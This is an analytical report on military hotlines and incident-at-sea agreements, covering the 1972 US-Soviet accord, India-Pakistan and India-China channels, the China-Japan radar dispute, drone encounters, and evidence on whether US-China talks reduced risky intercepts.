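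The Americans radioed the Chinese ship and asked for the glider back. According to the Pentagon, the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but ignored the request and sailed off. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" of the United States and demanded its return. China's defense ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to keep it from endangering passing ships. It also complained about American surveillance near China, which was its real grievance. The two militaries discussed the matter, and on December 20 a Chinese ship handed the glider to the destroyer USS Mustin near where the Chinese had taken it.

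The Rules of Behavior were two years old by then, but they did little to help. The ships communicated by radio and kept clear of each other, so in that narrow sense everyone behaved safely. But the rules did not cover what the Chinese captain should do with a machine floating in the water, so he could treat it as lost property, which he could never have done with a crewed boat. Diplomats settled the affair in five days, less than half the time they needed to free the EP-3 crew in 2001, partly because there was no crew to release and no pilot had died.

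### Rougher treatment, lower stakes

Other encounters suggest the same trade-off. In March 2023, two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it until one of them struck its propeller. Its operators had to bring it down in the water. The US defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs each spoke to his Russian counterpart the next day, even though Russia was at war in Ukraine. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off. He said that killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

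The lack of a crew therefore seems to make leaders more patient. It may also make pilots and captains bolder, because they know they won't kill anyone. And a government may send a drone where it would hesitate to send people. In January 2026 a Chinese military reconnaissance drone flew over Pratas, a Taiwan-controlled island in the South China Sea, according to Taiwan's defense ministry, which protested. The Chinese military called the flight normal training. A crewed aircraft would have put its pilot at risk and forced the island's garrison to make a much harder decision.

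Whether drones make the region safer depends on which effect is larger, and there have been too few cases to tell. The patience might not last if a drone hit a crewed ship. If an American drone collided with a Chinese frigate and killed sailors, Washington would have no crew whose account it could offer in its defense. Beijing would also want to know whether a person had been steering the drone.

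### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modeled it on the 1972 agreement in which the US and Soviet navies accepted rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. They also discussed steps such as marking autonomous systems so that others can recognize them and keeping them out of certain areas.

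The United States and China could start by adding another annex to the Rules of Behavior, and their maritime safety officers could review it each year. To be useful, the annex would have to specify how close a drone may come to a crewed ship and what it does when it loses contact with its operators. It would also have to specify whom a captain calls when a drone doesn't respond, whether the captain may pick it up, and how soon it must be returned. Neither side would have to reveal how its software works to settle these points.

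One objection is that predictable machines are easy to exploit. If Chinese captains know that an American drone always turns away at 500 yards, they can force it out of any area they like. Human crews are harder to force away because nobody is sure what they will do, as the near-collision of the Decatur and the Lanzhou showed. A navy would therefore want its drones to be a little unpredictable, although a safety agreement needs them to be predictable. The negotiators could reduce the problem by binding the approaching ship as well, so that deliberately forcing a drone away would also break the rules.

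Secrecy causes more trouble, because armed forces use many drones for being hard to see. Bright markings and a radio beacon would make a glider of little use for spying. Washington and Beijing might agree to mark surface vessels and large aircraft, but they would almost certainly leave out underwater craft, which are what they have quarreled about. Neither side can tell from outside whether a person or a program is steering, so special rules for autonomous craft would depend on each side's honesty. Applying the same rules to all uncrewed craft would be simpler.

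China's old objection to legalizing American surveillance near its coast would apply here too, and drones make that surveillance cheaper and easier to sustain. Many Chinese officers would think a rule protecting American gliders from seizure favored the side that uses them most. That argument is weaker now than in 2016, because China also operates underwater gliders and long-range drones, and some of them will end up in foreign nets. Both navies would give up very little by promising to return, within a fixed number of days, any drone they pick up, without conceding that it had a right to be there.

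## Is there evidence that hotlines and incident agreements reduce danger?

There is fairly good evidence that regular meetings between two navies can end particular dangerous practices, but less evidence that hotlines reduce danger. The longest record comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement much like the later US-Chinese Rules of Behavior.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

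In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into one that sailed wherever American ships operated. After several collisions and unsafe flybys, the United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted two years later. Soviet warships and American destroyers had two more serious collisions, in April 1970 and October 1971. According to the encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because they kept to practical matters. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972.

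Each side promised to follow the international rules of navigation, use standard signals, and avoid hindering operations such as carrier flights. Crews were not to simulate attacks or shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides also had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, pass information about incidents through naval attachés, and meet every year. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover civilian ships.

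The agreement set no minimum distances. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that Moscow wanted them and dropped the demand only on the understanding that the two sides could discuss it again later. The agreement also had no rules for encounters between submarines, because the United States insisted on leaving them out.

Incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). That compares two long periods, so it can't show whether the fall began before the agreement or how much the agreement contributed. Other things also changed in those years: the two governments signed nearly a dozen agreements at the same summit, including limits on nuclear weapons, and American forces left Vietnam, where the war had brought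 the two navies close together.

Incidents in the air had already become less common without any agreement. More than a hundred American and Soviet airmen died between 1945 and 1960, mostly in incidents involving American reconnaissance flights. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) reports that such incidents dropped sharply once satellites could do much of the reconnaissance.

Individual cases are better evidence than the overall trend. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, American officers raised it at the next annual meeting, "and those practices stopped." The Soviets also complained about how American pilots approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the meetings nearly broke down. In April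 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington counted six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress, and two weeks later the Americans were in Moscow, though they refused the more lavish entertainment.

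The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Sylvester Foley, recalled that the harassment stopped.

These accounts come from Americans who took part and had reason to be proud of the agreement. Moscow may have had other reasons to stop. But good relations can't explain the results, because relations in the early 1980s were terrible.

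The agreement worked less well when a government was deliberately sending a message. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped American ones in the Black Sea because Moscow rejected their claim to innocent passage through its waters. In April 2016 Russian jets flew within about 30 feet of the destroyer USS Donald Cook. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports that the two countries reaffirmed the agreement two months later at a meeting in Naples, but in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

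The comparison with China has another weakness. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an article that opposes copying the 1972 text, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free access to the world's oceans. Washington and Beijing disagree about military activity off China's coast. The article also objects to giving China the status of a global naval power, but this argument is weaker now that China's navy has grown.

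### India and China: rules without a settled border

India and China had detailed rules for their disputed Himalayan border. In 1993 and 1996 they agreed to respect the line separating their forces and not to open fire within two kilometers of it. Local commanders could also meet at fixed points. Soldiers nevertheless scuffled in several places in May 2020. Senior officers met on June 6 and agreed to pull troops back, but on June 15 the two sides fought in the Galwan valley with stones and clubs. Twenty Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died, the first combat deaths on the border in 45 years.

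The two armies had been talking before the clash, so a lack of contact does not explain it. They disagreed about where the line ran, and each saw the other's patrols as intrusions. The ban on firearms seems to have held that night, which may have prevented a much larger battle. It weakened afterward, and soldiers fired warning shots that September.

After the clash, the two governments increased contact. Their corps commanders met more than twenty times, and in August 2021 the armies opened a new local hotline in Sikkim. Soldiers brawled again in December 2022, but nobody died. The talks probably helped, but so did buffer zones that kept patrols apart. The standoff did not fully end until October 2024, with a political agreement announced shortly before President Xi met Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

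### India and Pakistan: a hotline that worked on the fourth day

The Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations, the senior officers who plan and run their armies' campaigns, have a hotline call scheduled every Tuesday at 10 a.m., even when there is no emergency. According to Open's *The All-Weather Hotline*, this practice has survived wars, although political leaders still make the main decisions about escalation.

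In early May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery for four days, after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls it their worst direct fighting since 1999. The two countries' directors general of military operations spoke on the hotline at 3:35 p.m. Indian time on May 10 and agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. India's director general, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said his Pakistani counterpart had proposed the halt, according to IANS's *Pakistan proposed military pause, reveals India*. By the next day, India was accusing Pakistan of violating the ceasefire.

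The hotline's share of the credit for the ceasefire depends partly on which account is right. Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo* (2025) reports that President Trump stressed the American role, Pakistan named several governments that had helped, and India played down the role of all of them. In every account, the hotline failed to prevent four days of fighting, but once leaders were ready to stop, two officers who already knew how to reach each other could set a ceasefire time within an hour and a half.

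Two other episodes point in different directions. In February 2021 the directors general issued a joint statement reaffirming a 2003 ceasefire, and firing across the line in Kashmir fell significantly, according to Nukta. They could hardly have kept that promise without their governments' support. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan reportedly prepared to retaliate. Hotlines are meant for such accidents, but the two sides reportedly did not use theirs, according to *Call Me, Maybe*, a review of hotline research for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge.

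### China and Japan: a disputed warning

China and Japan began operating a communication system for ships and aircraft in 2018 and added a hotline between their defense ministries in March 2023. On December 6, 2025, a J-15 fighter from the Chinese aircraft carrier Liaoning intermittently pointed its radar at Japanese F-15s southeast of Okinawa. A fighter can use radar to search or to aim a weapon, so a pilot who detects it may not know whether an attack is coming.

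The Japan-China hotline did not appear to work after the radar incident, according to sources quoted in Jiji Press' *Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* (2025). Tokyo does not publish records of the hotline's use. Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls*, a weaker source, cites Japanese officials who said the ministries had used it only once, for a 20-minute courtesy call soon after it opened. The ministries did not use it in July 2024, when a Japanese destroyer accidentally entered Chinese waters.

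But the two navies had been in contact on the day of the radar incident. A Chinese outlet released what it said was a recording of a Chinese ship telling the Japanese navy that flight training was about to start. Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi acknowledged the notice but said it lacked "sufficient information" to avoid danger, according to Jiji Press' *Koizumi Raps China's Info Prior to Radar Incident as Insufficient* (2025). China's defense ministry repeatedly said it had warned Japan in advance, and the notice became part of the dispute over who had caused the incident.

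On December 12 Koizumi discussed the incident with Hegseth by phone for about 40 minutes, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, December 12, 2025* (2025). Beijing was already furious with Tokyo that autumn over the prime minister's remarks about defending Taiwan. Beijing may have left the hotline unused for the same reason it refused Austin's call about the balloon, but neither government has explained what happened.

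### Did US-Chinese talks reduce risky intercepts?

From autumn 2021 to autumn 2023, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US forces and around 100 cases of risky Chinese behavior toward other countries' forces. Admiral John Aquilino, then head of US Indo-Pacific Command, said in October 2023 that he had asked to speak to the PLA's Eastern and Southern Theater commanders for two and a half years without success, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

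After the Woodside summit that November, military talks resumed and the intercepts became less common. The US Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) says that China had made fewer intercepts since late 2023 than in the previous two years, but that its forces continued unsafe maneuvers near American allies. CBS News reported that the increase in talks had "coincided" with the fall in intercepts, but the timing alone does not show that the talks caused it.

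Unsafe Chinese intercepts of US aircraft decreased while most military channels were still closed, so the timing doesn't support the idea that talks between officers caused the fall. According to CNN's *China’s unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off*, the last major case of 2023 was on October 24, when a Chinese fighter came within 10 feet of an American B-52 bomber. That was three weeks before the summit, eight weeks before General Brown's call with General Liu, and more than five months before the maritime safety officers met. The earlier rise in intercepts had also begun while most channels were open, before Beijing suspended talks in August 2022.

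A single political decision could explain both changes. China's foreign minister arrived in Washington two days after the B-52 incident to prepare for the summit. If Xi wanted the meeting to succeed, he had a reason to restrain his pilots and restore the talks. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for the region, had called the intercepts a "centralized campaign" to make the United States change its operations. If he was right, Beijing could end the campaign with an order, without safety meetings changing how pilots behaved.

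Ratner gave a different explanation in the US Department of Defense's *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS* (2024), crediting the Pentagon's decision to publish images of the intercepts and "very senior level diplomacy". Publicity may have helped, though the B-52 incident came a week after the Pentagon released its largest set of images. Chance may also have contributed, because the Pentagon had reported a spike in October, and an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one.

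American allies kept complaining about Chinese conduct after Woodside, which also suggests a political choice rather than a general improvement in pilot safety. The Philippines accused Chinese vessels of harassing its ships in December 2023, a month after the summit. In May 2024 Australia protested that a Chinese fighter had released flares in front of one of its navy helicopters, and it made a similar complaint about a patrol plane in February 2025. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found record Chinese military activity around Taiwan that year and a record 163 operations in the South China Sea. Much of this was legal training, so it does not measure unsafe flying, but it shows that Beijing had not adopted a general policy of restraint.

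### What the Chinese counts add

Fewer American flights would also have meant fewer intercepts. The best public figures on the flights come from the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a Beijing think tank that tracks American ships and aircraft through open data. SCSPI says its counts are incomplete. It strongly opposes the flights, but its figures do not always support that position.

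SCSPI counted about 1,000 American reconnaissance sorties over the South China Sea in 2024, with no significant increase since 2022, according to Global Times (2025). The number of flights stayed roughly level while intercepts fell. The flights themselves may have become less provocative. SCSPI wrote that the United States had reduced its provocative close-in missions that year and shown "greater risk-control awareness". Beijing could read the same data as evidence that American restraint had reduced the danger.

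SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2026) puts the 2025 total at about 1,200 and attributes the increase mainly to drones and to bases in the Philippines. But American warships sailed through the Taiwan Strait less often every year, from 12 times in 2021 to nine in 2022, six in 2023, five in 2024 and three in 2025. That decline began well before the talks resumed and continued while they were suspended.

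Short-term changes are even harder to interpret. RANE's *U.S. Reconnaissance Flights in the South China Sea Drop 30% in February* (2026) reports 72 sorties that month, down from 102 in January. Trump was then preparing to visit Beijing, but the United States had also sent a large air and naval force to the Middle East. A reader who knew only about the visit might have attributed the drop to diplomacy rather than to a shortage of aircraft.

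### What statistical research can show

A proper test would compare many pairs of rivals, with and without channels, over many years. Researchers at the University of Tübingen built a dataset for such a test between 2007 and 2009. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, covers 125 pairs of states that had been strategic rivals in or after 1939, meaning that each saw the other as a threatening competitor. It records which security agreements and organizations each pair shared in every year from 1945 to 2006. It has 5,959 observations, one per pair per year, and covers 303 measures: 187 bilateral treaties, 61 multilateral treaties and 55 international organizations.

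The researchers read each founding text and rated the measure on a five-point scale.

| Level | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange information once | India-China agreement on peace along their border |
| 2 | Accept a single limit on behavior | India-Pakistan declaration against chemical weapons, 1992 |
| 3 | Exchange information regularly | US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 |
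| 4 | Accept continuing limits, with verification | Argentina-Brazil agreement on peaceful nuclear energy, 1991 |
| 5 | Combine parts of their defense or foreign policy | US-West German air defense program, 1989 |

The ratings reflect how effective the researchers expected each type of measure to be, based on how burdensome it would be for a state to accept. The Soviet agreement has a better reputation than the Indian one and scores two levels higher, but the higher score is not evidence that it worked better. The dataset can help other researchers test whether such measures prevent conflict.

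The effect of these measures would also be difficult to test. The scale rests on an assumption by Bernauer and colleagues that a state is unlikely to accept a costly measure unless it wants better relations. If so, pairs of states with strong measures would probably fight less anyway, and a simple comparison would overstate the measures' effect. The data also generally leave out the dates when states abandoned a measure. This would be a serious gap in a study of China, because a suspended meeting would look the same as one that officers still attended.

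Research on hotlines is at an earlier stage. Simon and Simon, who studied messages between US President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, describe the literature as "scant" and mostly descriptive or prescriptive. *Call Me, Maybe* classed 85.7 percent of the declassified hotline messages from the 1967 Middle East war as crisis management, 4.8 percent as threats and 9.5 percent as mixed or unclear, proportions that would fit a set of only 21 messages. The count shows what the leaders used the line for, but not whether the war would have gone differently without it. The review suggests running wargames with and without a hotline, and found no example of anyone doing so.

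### Three views of the evidence

Winkler, a naval historian who wrote a book on incidents at sea, believes communication channels keep accidents from escalating. He argues that negotiators designed the 1972 agreement for tense periods, when a government could mistake one captain's error for an act of war. Steven Miller, in *Nuclear Hotlines*, sees hotlines as imperfect but important barriers between an accident and nuclear war. The Soviet response to the 1983 protest and the quick arrangement of the May 2025 ceasefire support this view. In December 1984, Moscow also reportedly used its hotline to warn Washington about a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg and crashed in Finland. This may be another example, but there is little documentation.

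Critics answer that nobody knows how these events would have ended without a channel. Governments may also leave a line unused when it could help. In November 1983 Soviet officials apparently feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for an attack, but there is no known hotline message about it. Ratner avoids this problem by making a more modest case for talks with China. He doubted that the talks would change Beijing's strategy, but thought Washington sometimes had to explain what it was about to do, or warn the PLA against a particular action. His colleague Michael Chase gave the example of telling Chinese officials in advance that the United States would not respond to a cyberattack as they seemed to expect.

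The Pentagon's more recent assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), comes closer to the view that communication channels fail when relations do. It says Beijing's record of cancellations suggests that it uses military contact to punish or reward the United States. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained that earlier hotlines had rung "kind of endlessly in empty rooms". The suspensions of 2010 and 2022 support this view, as does the silence between Beijing and Tokyo in 2025. The data on intercepts also fit it, since intercepts declined and talks resumed after relations between the leaders improved.

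Some channels keep working when relations are bad. Soviet officers kept meeting their American counterparts after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations spoke during a war. In November 2024, Chinese and American officers held maritime safety talks even though China's defense minister refused to meet his American counterpart that month. Chase said Beijing was less likely to cancel working-level meetings than those between senior leaders. Routine contact may last longer because canceling it attracts less attention and so sends a weaker message. But Beijing did cancel the maritime safety meetings in 2022.

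Many Chinese officers have the opposite worry, that channels work well enough to encourage risk-taking. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that participants in an American workshop said the PLA saw confidence-building measures as "disadvantageous" and as normalizing "increasingly brazen behavior". This account is secondhand, but it matches Zhou Bo's complaint that safety rules could help legalize American surveillance. A commander who believes a phone call can contain an accident may approve a flight he would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

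American sorties rose from about 1,000 in 2024 to about 1,200 in 2025, as would be expected if crisis channels encouraged the flights, but SCSPI itself attributes the rise to drones and Philippine bases. American flights were also about as frequent in 2022, when Beijing suspended the talks, as in 2024, when they resumed. If the channels encouraged flights, the suspension should have made Washington more cautious, and there is little sign that it did. American officials would also say that the missions are necessary and that they would fly them with or without a hotline. The Chinese worry is harder to dismiss for future decisions that the public can't see, such as how close to the coast a planner sends a drone once he has a number to call if it crashes.
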